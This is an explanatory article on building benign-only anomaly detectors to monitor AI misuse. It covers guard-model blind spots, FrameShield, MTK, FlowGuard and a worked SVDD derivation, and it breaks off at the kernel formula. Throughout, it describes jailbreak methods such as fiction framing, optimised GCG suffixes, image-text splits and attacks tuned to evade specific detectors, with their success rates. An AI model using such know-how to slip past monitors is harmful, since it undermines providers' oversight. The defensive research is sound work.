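# One-class and multimodal anomaly detection for AI misuse monitoring

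## What a misuse monitor trained only on benign use does

A misuse monitor checks how people use an AI service and flags use that breaks the provider's rules or causes harm. It may cover single prompts, the model's outputs, whole sessions, or everything an account does over several weeks. When it flags something, the provider can withhold the answer, pass the case to a human reviewer, or restrict the account.

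Many misuse monitors learn from examples of harm, but others train only on legitimate requests and flag whatever does not resemble them. These are called one-class methods because they train on examples of a single class. Providers can use them when legitimate requests are plentiful but confirmed misuse is scarce and keeps changing, as people whose requests fail try other wordings. The review *One-Class Classification* (2013) describes the usual case for such methods as one where the negative class is "either absent, poorly sampled or not well defined". Writers often trace the name to Moya and Hush's *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification* (1996), although Moya had already described a "one-class classifier" in an earlier paper, *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition*.

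### From benign examples to a flag

Customers might use a general assistant for coding, homework, translation, and security work such as testing their own company's network for weaknesses. These legitimate users and tasks make up the benign population, which the monitor should let through. To build the monitor, the provider collects benign examples, turns each one into a point, and fits a region around the points. The monitor then scores each new request by its position relative to that region and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

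The examples collected for training determine what the monitor treats as normal use. The provider would sample past requests from all four kinds of customer and try to remove any misuse. Research teams usually pool public datasets instead. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) took about 40,000 prompts from three collections of ordinary instructions. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) pooled about 206,000 examples for each language model they tested.

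Next, the monitor gives each request a position, which is a list of numbers. These numbers can be an embedding, computed by a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Ganguly and colleagues combine three such models. The numbers can also be the assistant's own activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input. Chen and colleagues record these at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the assistant's reply. If the numbers are well chosen, a request to fix a Python loop lands near other coding requests and far from a request to translate a lease.

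Fitting a region means deciding which parts of this space count as normal. The simplest choice is one sphere around nearly all the benign points, which is the idea behind support vector data description (SVDD). But the assistant's points probably form at least four clumps with few points between them, and a sphere large enough to hold all four also counts the space between them as normal. The provider could instead give each clump its own region.

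Each clump is a mode, a concentration of similar benign examples, and a population with several modes is multimodal. In writing about AI, "multimodal" more often means that a model accepts more than one kind of data. *Shieldstral* (2026), for instance, describes a "multimodal safety classifier" that takes images as well as text. From here on, "multimodal" has only the statistical meaning, and "image-and-text" is used for the other.

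With a region in place, every new request gets an anomaly score, a number that rises as the request becomes less like the benign examples. The simpler of the two methods that Chen and colleagues propose shows how little this can involve. A network called a sparse autoencoder first rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. A standard algorithm then groups the benign points into clusters and records the centre of each. For a new input $x$, the method finds the nearest centre and computes

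$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in S} |z_j(x) - \mu_j|$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the new input, $\mu_j$ is its average strength in the nearest cluster, and $S$ is the set of features most often active across the benign data.

Finally, the monitor compares $s(x)$ with a threshold and flags the input if the score is higher. A provider can set the threshold from benign data alone, for example at the score that 95% of held-out benign requests stay below, so no stage requires examples of misuse.

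Suppose someone now asks the assistant for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and displays a ransom demand. If the request is far from both the coding and the security clumps, the monitor flags it, even though the benign examples contained nothing about ransomware. It would also flag a request to translate a medieval charter if no training example were similar, so the method continually risks false alarms on new legitimate uses.

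This approach assumes that misuse looks different from benign use in whatever space the provider has chosen. Ganguly and colleagues state the assumption more openly than most. They hold that legitimate prompts, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region, and that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is an empirical claim, though in places they treat it as true by definition, and it is more plausible for some kinds of misuse than for others. A prompt filled with odd characters to defeat a safeguard is visibly unusual, but an intruder's question about a network may read just like one from a hired security tester.

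### Guard models and unfamiliar harm

The common alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples to judge prompts or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the open versions from LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies text against a list of risk types, to later systems such as ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and the multilingual Qwen3Guard. Training one can take a lot of data, such as the roughly 54.1 million samples assembled for *Shieldstral*. *Shieldstral* pairs each text with a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and converts how highly the model scores "yes" relative to "no" into a number between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

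A high score of that kind means that the text resembles what people labelled as violence or malware, whereas a high anomaly score means only that the text is unlike the benign examples. A guard model can therefore let the medieval charter through and attach a category to the ransomware request. With a design like Shieldstral's, the operator of a security product can also reword the question to suit its customers. These are advantages for known types of harm.

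Harm of an unknown type is difficult to catch with a classifier that only separates known classes. TU Delft's introductory page *One-class Classification* illustrates this with apples and pears. A classifier trained to separate the two gives every object one of the two labels, so an outlier that is neither gets labeled a pear. Moya, in *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, attributed this to open decision boundaries, which divide the whole space between the known classes and leave no region for objects that belong to none of them. A one-class method closes the boundary around its single class, but Tax and Duin (2001) explain that it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit, because the examples support it from one side only.

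Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that detectors of harm fail in this way on language-model data, in *False Sense of Security*. They studied probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input, trained to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. For each of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes on one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then measured accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets and on datasets not used in training.

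The probes classified 98.8% to 100% of familiar data correctly. On two unseen malicious collections, they caught only 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had 99.4% accuracy on familiar data but caught none of the HarmBench prompts. Probes on larger models were not consistently better. The probes made fewer errors on unseen benign prompts from a collection called Dolly, but still wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of them.

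Further experiments indicated that the probes had largely learned how the malicious datasets were worded. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified most of the rewrites as malicious, and their accuracy fell from about 99% on the originals to between 8% and 37%. When the team paraphrased the harmless rewrites, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. A naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

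This failure is the main argument for leaving labelled harmful examples out of training, but the argument has two limits. Each probe learned from a single malicious dataset of at most 500 prompts, far less data than a serious provider would use. The failure was also in the probes, not in the underlying language models. When asked to classify prompts as safe or harmful, three of those models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on every dataset tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

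The drop is smaller when the training data is more varied. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compiled 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts and held out each in turn, training probes on the other 17 and testing them on the held-out one. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC (a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to a pooled 0.912 on unseen ones. The probes caught 98.9% of one unseen attack collection but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

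Full guard models have similar blind spots. In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. All of them did worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public collections, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. However, only 145 of the prompts were new, and many of those were framed as business or research requests, so part of the drop may be because the new prompts were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

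Detectors trained on labelled harm lose accuracy on kinds of harm missing from their training data, and the drop seems to depend heavily on how varied that data was. This is a good reason to try modelling benign use. But a benign-only monitor may not do better on the same prompts, because a harmful command worded like the ordinary commands in Alpaca might also lie close to benign use.

### Measuring a monitor

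Such comparisons require a few standard measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misuse that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign use that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the monitor catches more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate customers. The table gives invented results for the assistant from a test with 1,000 benign requests and 100 cases of misuse.

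| Threshold | Benign requests flagged | Misuse flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10 | 30 | 1% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 60 | 5% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 80 | 15% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 400 | 95 | 40% | 95% |

Researchers often fix one rate and report the other. This monitor's TPR at 5% FPR is 60%, meaning it catches 60% of misuse when it flags 5% of benign requests. Its FPR at 95% TPR is 40%, so catching 95% of misuse requires flagging 40% of benign requests.

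AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random misuse example scores higher than a random benign one, which equals the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. Connecting the points in the table with straight lines, after adding endpoints where both rates are 0% and where both are 100%, gives an area of about 0.89.

That figure makes a monitor with a 40% false positive rate at the strict setting sound respectable, and real results can mislead in the same way. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the simpler benign-only method of Chen and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.937, and their probe trained with labelled harm has 0.972. At a 5% false positive rate, the benign-only method catches 45.7% of the misuse and the probe catches 90.5%. The gap is much smaller in AUROC because AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including many that no provider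 would tolerate.

The choice of test data matters at least as much. One version of Ganguly and colleagues' monitor has an FPR at 95% TPR of 2.0% when the misuse consists of offensive posts from the OffensEval collection, and 58.5% when it comes from HarmBench.

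## How benign users and tasks are turned into data

### The variety of legitimate use

A monitor that learns from benign use can only be as broad as its examples, and the large assistants have a very wide range of legitimate uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations with ChatGPT, which had some 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and only 4.2% were about programming.

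Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the assistant Claude, describes a different population. Coding made up 36% of Claude conversations in the September 2025 edition. The two companies categorize conversations differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but a boundary fitted to one service would probably fit the other poorly.

Most tasks are also rare. The January 2026 edition of the Index counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. If the other 76% were spread evenly over 3,000 tasks, a benign sample of 1,200 conversations would contain an average of 0.3 examples of each task, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about 2.5. Two of the monitors described below train on samples of about these sizes.

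The Index relies on Clio, a system for analysing conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance as a request to debug a Python script. Clio then embeds the summaries and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group those that lie close together. A language model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings, so debugging scripts might sit under programming help. To protect privacy, the summaries leave out identifying details and Clio discards groups with too few accounts.

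Since 2024 Anthropic has extended the method through the Index. The first edition, in February 2025, matched conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. Later editions added traffic from businesses that build on Claude, and estimated how complex each task was and whether Claude completed it.

Clio's hierarchy shows why there is no single correct number of modes. Programming can be one mode, or debugging, web design and database work can each be one. The privacy rule also matters if such groups are reused to represent normal use, because the groups it discards may contain the rare legitimate tasks that a monitor is most likely to flag.

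### What counts as one example

Before computing any numbers, the provider has to decide what each point will stand for, because the choice limits what the monitor can notice.

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Odd wording or an odd request, before the assistant answers | Purpose, and anything said earlier |
| Conversation | Gradual escalation; explanations that make a request innocent | Work split across several conversations |
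| Session | The order of actions in one sitting, such as an agent's tool calls | Habits that develop over weeks |
| Account | A sudden change in a customer's tasks, hours or volume | Which person is using a shared login |
| Organisation | Similar behaviour across many accounts | One employee's misuse among many colleagues' work |

Larger units also take longer to collect. A prompt-level monitor can block an answer, but an account-level monitor may need days of activity before its score is informative. It can, however, find misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic, for example, used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam meant to push websites up search rankings. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules even though no single conversation did.

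One user's requests can fall into several modes. A nurse might ask about drug interactions at work, then translate a letter from her landlord and get help with her son's algebra. These requests fall into three modes, each shared with thousands of other users. If the provider averages her requests into one account-level point, that point may land between the modes, where few individual requests lie. A better account-level description would record the share of her requests in each mode.

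The provider can also compare a request with the whole population or only with the customer's own past. The two methods can give different results. A translator's first question about organic chemistry is new for that customer but ordinary for the population, and an antivirus company's daily stream of malware samples is ordinary for the company but strange for almost everyone else. Comparing customers only with their own past doesn't work for new accounts, and it would treat misuse that had been there from the start as normal.

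How the provider samples benign traffic changes what the monitor learns. A few automated customers with huge volumes can dominate the sample if the provider draws requests at random, whereas occasional users dominate if it draws accounts at random and takes one request from each.

### Representations

The simplest representation of a request is a text embedding, a list of numbers whose length is fixed however long the text is. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) used three embedding models, which produce lists of 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. All three take context into account, so the word "apple" affects the embedding of a recipe differently from that of a question about computers.

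Prompts can be close in meaning but differ in purpose. Ayub and Majumdar embedded 467,057 prompts, about 24% of them malicious, and plotted them in two dimensions by three methods. None of the plots showed a clear gap between malicious and benign prompts. Such plots discard much of the information in the embeddings, and in one method the two plotted dimensions held only about a quarter of the variation. But even classifiers trained on the full embeddings, with labelled examples of both kinds, reached an AUROC of at most 0.764.

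To use activations, the designer must choose both a layer and a token, because a language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a separate list of numbers for every token. The last token of the user's request is the first point where the activations can reflect the whole request. A few formatting tokens follow before the reply begins, and the activations at the last of these can also reflect how the model is about to respond. Chen and colleagues use activations from the end of the reply, which can reflect the answer as well. Collecting activations takes almost no extra compute because the deployed model already produces them, but the provider needs access to the model's internals and would normally have to refit the monitor after replacing the model.

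A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that converts an activation into strengths for thousands of features, and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from those strengths. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. Ideally, each feature then represents one recognisable thing, such as legal language or Python errors, whereas a single number in the original activation may respond to several. Chen and colleagues credit this sparsity with making benign-only detection workable. However, the features are learned for reconstruction, so they may not capture the differences that matter for misuse.

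Behavioural counts measure how an account is used, without considering the content of its requests. For each account and each day, a provider might record the number of requests, the median gap between them, the share made at night, the number of tool calls per task and the share of calls that failed. Because volumes vary enormously between customers, the provider would usually take logarithms and then scale each count by its normal spread. An account that goes from 20 requests a day to 20,000 stands out even if every request is ordinary. A company that has just launched a successful product also stands out, but a person who asks one dangerous question does not.

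### Monitoring how a request is framed

Most of these representations mix together everything about an input. Some benign-only designs are instead meant to measure one property that misuse should disturb. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FrameShield, which measures how a request is presented. The paper treats a prompt as a goal plus a framing. An attacker varies the framing until the model complies, for example by presenting a request for help cheating in an online exam as a scene for a film script.

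To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, Farzam and colleagues built a collection of 6,269 prompts, most written by GPT-4.1. Many pairs of prompts share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. The researchers then trained two small networks on a language model's activations, one to produce a goal vector and the other to produce a framing vector. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. Other terms in the training objective discourage overlap between the two vectors and require that together they can rebuild the original activation.

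The detector itself uses about 1,200 benign prompts. It computes the mean and covariance of their framing vectors and re-expresses each vector in $d$ independent directions, ordered from most to least variable and scaled to the benign spread. If $z_i(x)$ is a new prompt's position in direction $i$, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=r+1}^{d} z_i(x)^2$$

where the first $r$ directions, which the sum leaves out, hold 80% of the benign variation. Without that omission, $s(x)$ would be the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the spread in each direction. FrameShield therefore tolerates the main ways in which benign framings differ and reacts to departures in directions where they hardly vary. It flags scores above the 95th percentile. With a single mean and covariance, it treats all benign framings as one region.

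Farzam and colleagues report that FrameShield, when it reads the last layer, is 58% to 82% accurate across eight language models on their own collection. When they instead chose the layer that best separated 125 benign from 125 harmful prompts, accuracy ranged from 74% to 94%. An earlier activation-based detector, JBShield, scored 59% to 75%. Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so these figures do not give the false positive rate. On categories of goal that the benign reference sample had not covered, accuracy with the chosen layer fell from 94% to 65% on one Qwen model but rose from 76% to 83% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

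Only the last step of FrameShield is benign-only, because the networks that produce the framing vectors were also trained on harmful prompts. How far the score depends on framing is also unclear. Some of the benign prompts are jailbreaks with a harmless goal substituted, such as a film script about protecting music from piracy, and a pure measure of framing could not tell these from the originals. The framing vector only partly separates framing from the goal. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, framing explained 22% of the vector's variation and the goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues left some overlap on purpose, arguing that detection may need it, so part of FrameShield's success may come from recognising harmful goals.

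### Tracking neighbours through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) records which known prompts a new prompt lies near at every layer of the model. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expected benign prompts to stay near other benign prompts throughout. They expected a jailbreak, which wraps a harmful request in text that makes the model comply, to lie near harmful prompts in some layers and drift towards benign ones in others.

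MTK needs a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest benign one. If the three closest references are malicious and the fourth is benign, the rank at that layer is 4. In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign references to reduce noise. For a model with 32 layers, it turns each prompt into a list of 32 average ranks, which do not depend on the scale of the activations.

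An isolation forest then learns what benign lists of ranks look like. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks one number from the list and splits the data at a random value. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that MTK flags 5% of held-out benign prompts.

Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.94 and ranked first among eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. Against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, it caught 93% of jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. The 19% figure matters to a large service because even 0.1% of its benign requests could be an enormous number.

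MTK also caught most prompts from attackers who knew how it worked. Zhang and colleagues optimised GCG prompts to resemble benign ones in the model's activations, and MTK caught 76% of them on a Llama 2 model and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors, each facing an attack designed against it, caught between 0% and 28%.

The isolation forest trains only on benign lists, but the ranks depend on 800 known malicious prompts. Without those references, the nearest reference would always be benign, so every rank would be trivial. MTK therefore uses no jailbreak examples, as its designers say, but it does use harmful prompts. MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 55% for a detector called SelfDefend. This result needs caution because the test prompts and a quarter of MTK's benign references came from the same collection, OR-Bench.

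### Comparing what the picture and the text predict

FlowGuard applies to image-and-text models, where an attacker can split a harmful request between a picture and a question that each look innocent. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of household chemicals with the question "What can I cook with this?" FlowGuard runs the model three times: with the question alone, with the picture and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with the picture and question together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the reply, and these distributions are written $P_t$ for text, $P_v$ for vision and $P_m$ for both.

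From them FlowGuard computes four numbers:

$$U_v = D(P_m \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D(P_m \,\|\, P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t, P_v), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(P_t) + H(P_v)\right] - H(P_m)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the second distribution gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the first. $U_v$ measures how much adding the picture changes the text-only prediction, and $U_t$ measures how much adding the question changes the picture-only prediction. JSD is a symmetric measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1, so $R$ is high when picture and text agree. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $S$ is positive when the model is more certain with the combined input than it is on average with the separate inputs. In one test, $S$ averaged +0.42 on benign inputs and −0.31 under an attack that optimised both picture and text.

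Yeon and colleagues trained FlowGuard's isolation forest on 10,000 benign picture-and-question pairs from the public VQAv2 dataset. An input's anomaly score is $2^{-h/c}$, where $h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and $c$ is the number expected in a random tree. FlowGuard flags inputs that score above the standard threshold of 0.5, which are those isolated in fewer splits than expected. It uses no harmful examples at any stage, which makes it the most strictly benign-only of these designs.

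At this threshold, FlowGuard flagged 2.4% of benign inputs, and its overall AUROC was 0.942. On the image-and-text model LLaVA, an attack called Universal Master Key obtained harmful replies 96% of the time without a defence and 8.7% of the time with FlowGuard. Text-only attacks were harder for FlowGuard to stop. A long prompt filled with fake dialogues succeeded 14.2% of the time with FlowGuard, compared with 8.5% with the guard model Llama Guard 4. A plausible reason is that FlowGuard detects conflict between image and text, and a text-only attack may create little of it.

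### Whether the detector matters once the features are good

Zhang and colleagues replaced MTK's isolation forest with other detectors and described the results as consistently strong. They concluded that simple detectors are enough when the features are good. Yeon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on FlowGuard's four numbers. The table gives AUROC from both comparisons for detectors trained only on benign data.

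| Detector | MTK ranks, mean of three attacks | FlowGuard numbers, three attack collections |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.814 | not tested |
| One-class SVM | 0.878 | 0.545–0.742 |
| Autoencoder | not tested | 0.605–0.785 |
| Isolation forest | 0.938 | 0.878–0.915 |

PCA flags inputs that are poorly described by the main directions of variation in benign data, and an autoencoder flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. The next section is mostly about the one-class SVM, which separates benign points from the origin.

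These results contradict the claim. With PCA, MTK ranks a jailbreak below a benign prompt in 18.6% of pairs, three times as often as with an isolation forest. In FlowGuard's results, the one-class SVM performs close to chance on one of the collections. Part of the gap may come from tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for the isolation forest, and a one-class SVM is sensitive to how its input features are scaled, while an isolation forest is not. But a provider would also have to tune its detector, without labelled misuse as a guide.

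The choice of features also affects detection. When Yeon and colleagues gave their detector the raw scores of the 100 most likely first tokens instead of the four numbers, the average success rate of attacks rose from 8.3% to 31.5% and the false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 8.9%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, did much worse, with 62.1% of attacks succeeding.

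The performance of classifiers trained on labelled harm also depends on both the features and the detector. Ayub and Majumdar's AUROC rose from 0.637 with logistic regression to 0.764 with a random forest on the same embeddings, while the best and worst embedding models differed by 0.034 with the random forest. A good choice of one therefore can't make up for a poor choice of the other, and a benign-only result applies only to the pairing of features and detector that was tested.

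### Whether activations add anything to the model's own refusal

An assistant's activations may represent a request as harmful even when the assistant complies, in which case a monitor could use them to catch misuse that the model's safety training missed. The monitor may instead mostly detect that the model is about to refuse, which the provider could learn by reading the reply.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open models with 38 readers, which are methods for turning a model's activations into a harm score. One was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with those of the average harmful and the average harmless prompt. The test prompts were 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded to look like the opposite kind. Some harmful requests were embedded in persuasive arguments,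 and some harmless ones contained a violent-sounding word.

To find out what a score follows, they compared models that disagreed. Take only the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC with which A's harm score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way for B. Then compute

$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

$\Pi$ is 0 if both scores depend only on the text, because any success for A is then an equal failure for B, and it is positive if each score follows its own model's decision. For reference, the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal word gave $\Pi = 0.49$ on the reworded prompts.

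The value of $\Pi$ depended strongly on which token was read. At the last token of the request, all readers had $\Pi$ between 0.05 and 0.15, so they were largely independent of the model's decision. At the last token before the reply, Latent Guard reached 0.42.

Mishra and colleagues then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, typically 4.5%. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read just before the reply. Compared model by model, the later reading had a median advantage of 7.4 percentage points over refusal.

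Latent Guard's advantage over refusal is real, but it seems to come from reading the refusal decision more finely. Detectors built only to recognise that a refusal was coming did about as well. A simple classifier trained at the same position got worse with more examples of harm, falling from 8.2 points above refusal with 100 examples per class to 2.5 points below with 2,000, as it moved away from the refusal signal. Some of the gain also comes from the team counting refusals by searching replies for set phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were evasive, partial or refusals worded differently.

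The readings that were independent of refusal mostly performed about as well as ordinary text classifiers. With 2,000 examples per class, a linear classifier on activations from the end of the request had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for the same kind of classifier on text embeddings. However, the activation-based classifier's AUROC was 0.11 higher on harmful requests that used persuasion, and the advantage held in all 15 models. It also handled harmless prompts with alarming words much better than embeddings did, but at the threshold that suited those prompts, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

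Activations do seem to hold some information about harm that an embedding misses, but extracting it took thousands of labelled examples and did not produce a generally better monitor. A method trained only on benign data has no such labels to identify which differences matter. If it uses activations from just before the reply, one of the largest departures from benign use that it finds may be a sign that the assistant is about to refuse. Its results could then look good on prompts that the assistant would have declined anyway.

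This concern applies to FlowGuard in a weaker form, because it reads the probabilities of the reply's first token, where refusals begin. On LLaVA, however, two of its nine test attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence, so FlowGuard must be detecting something other than refusal on those. Most of the others succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time, so refusals could contribute more to their detection. Comparing MTK and FrameShield with the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate would help show how much they add.

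## One enclosing region: support vector data description and the one-class SVM

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the benign examples, whereas MTK and FlowGuard use isolation forests. *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced the method. It is a useful starting point for multimodal populations because, after a suitable transformation of the data, a single sphere can correspond to several separate regions in the original space.

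### Finding the smallest sphere

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the benign examples, each one a list of numbers such as an embedding. The sphere has centre $a$ and radius $R$. If every example had to be inside, one odd example could make the sphere enormous, so SVDD gives each example a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre may exceed $R^2$. It then solves

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi} \; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

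The constant $C$ sets the penalty for leaving examples outside the sphere. When $C$ is large, the sphere expands to include every example, and lowering $C$ gives a smaller sphere that leaves more examples out.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a non-negative multiplier to each constraint, here $\alpha_i$ for the distances and $\beta_i$ for the slacks, and combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

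$$L = R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\left(R^2 + \xi_i - \|x_i - a\|^2\right) - \sum_i \beta_i \xi_i$$

At the solution, the derivatives of $L$ with respect to $R$, $a$ and each $\xi_i$ are zero. These three conditions give

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

The centre is therefore a weighted average of the benign examples, with the multipliers $\alpha_i$ as weights. Substituting these conditions back into $L$ removes the centre, the radius and the slacks, and leaves a problem in the weights alone, known as the dual:

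$$\max_{\alpha} \; \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i \cdot x_i) - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

with the same limits on the weights. Here $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The expression equals the weighted average of the squared distances from the centre, so maximising it puts weight on the outermost examples.

An example inside the sphere has a weight of zero, and one outside has the maximum weight $C$. An example on the surface can have any weight from 0 to $C$. The examples with positive weights are the support vectors. They alone determine the centre, so the provider can discard the others after training.

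To test a new request $z$, the monitor computes its squared distance from the centre,

$$\|z - a\|^2 = z \cdot z - 2\sum_i \alpha_i\,(z \cdot x_i) + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

and flags the request if the result is greater than $R^2$. The squared distance is the anomaly score. The value of $R^2$ comes from applying the same formula to any support vector with a weight strictly between 0 and $C$, since such a vector lies on the surface.

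The derivation has a gap. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$, which is $2R(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i)$, to zero forces the weights to add up to 1 only if $R$ is not zero. Tax and Duin concluded that no solution exists when $C$ is below $1/N$, because $N$ weights of at most $C$ could not then add up to 1. The original problem does have a solution in that case, but it is useless: raising $R^2$ by 1 saves at most $NC$ in slack, which is less than 1, so the sphere shrinks to a point. A provider with 1,000 examples should therefore keep $C$ above 0.001. In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin discuss problems in the usual procedure that can lead people to misuse the method, and they derive the dual again more rigorously.

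### A worked example

Suppose two numbers describe each request, and the benign examples are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Let $C$ be at least 1, so that leaving an example outside the circle never lowers the objective. The smallest circle around all three has its centre at (1, 0) and a radius of 1. No smaller circle could hold the first two examples, because they are 2 apart. The third also lies on the circle.

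The weights are ½, ½ and 0, so the centre is ½(0, 0) + ½(2, 0) = (1, 0). The point (1, 1) is on the boundary but has zero weight, because deleting it would leave the circle unchanged. For a new request at (2, 1), the three terms of the distance formula are 5, −4 and 1, which add up to a squared distance of 2. This is more than the squared radius of 1, so the monitor flags the request.

Now suppose the training data also contain an example at (1, 5), perhaps from a customer with very unusual work or from misuse that the provider failed to remove. The new centre must be equally far from (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 5). It therefore lies at a height $c$ above (1, 0), where $1 + c^2 = (5 - c)^2$. This gives $c = 2.4$, so the centre moves to (1, 2.4) and the radius grows to 2.6. The area inside the circle is almost seven times as large as before, and most of it contains no benign examples. The monitor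 would now accept a request at (1, 4), which it would previously have flagged.

Slack limits this damage. In the new circle, (1, 5) has a weight of 0.48 and the two bottom corners have 0.26 each. If the provider sets $C$ to 0.4, the weight of (1, 5) can't exceed 0.4. The centre moves down to (1, 2), the radius shrinks to about 2.24, and (1, 5) lies outside the circle, at a distance of 3 from the centre. The objective is $5 + 0.4 \times 4 = 6.6$, slightly less than the 6.76 for the circle that includes every point.

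The circle is still much larger than the original because an excluded example still pulls the centre towards itself with weight $C$. With only four examples, $C$ can't go much lower before the method also excludes ordinary ones. With 1,000 examples, $C$ could be 0.02, and a single outlier would account for at most 2% of the centre's position.

### How one sphere becomes several regions

A sphere is a poor fit for most benign populations, but the dual and the distance formula use the examples only through inner products. The provider can therefore replace every inner product with a kernel $K(x, y)$, a measure of similarity that equals the inner product of $x$ and $y$ after some transformation $\varphi$ into a space with more dimensions. SVDD then fits a sphere in that space without anyone having to compute $\varphi$. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

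$$K(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - y\|^2}{s^2}\right)$$

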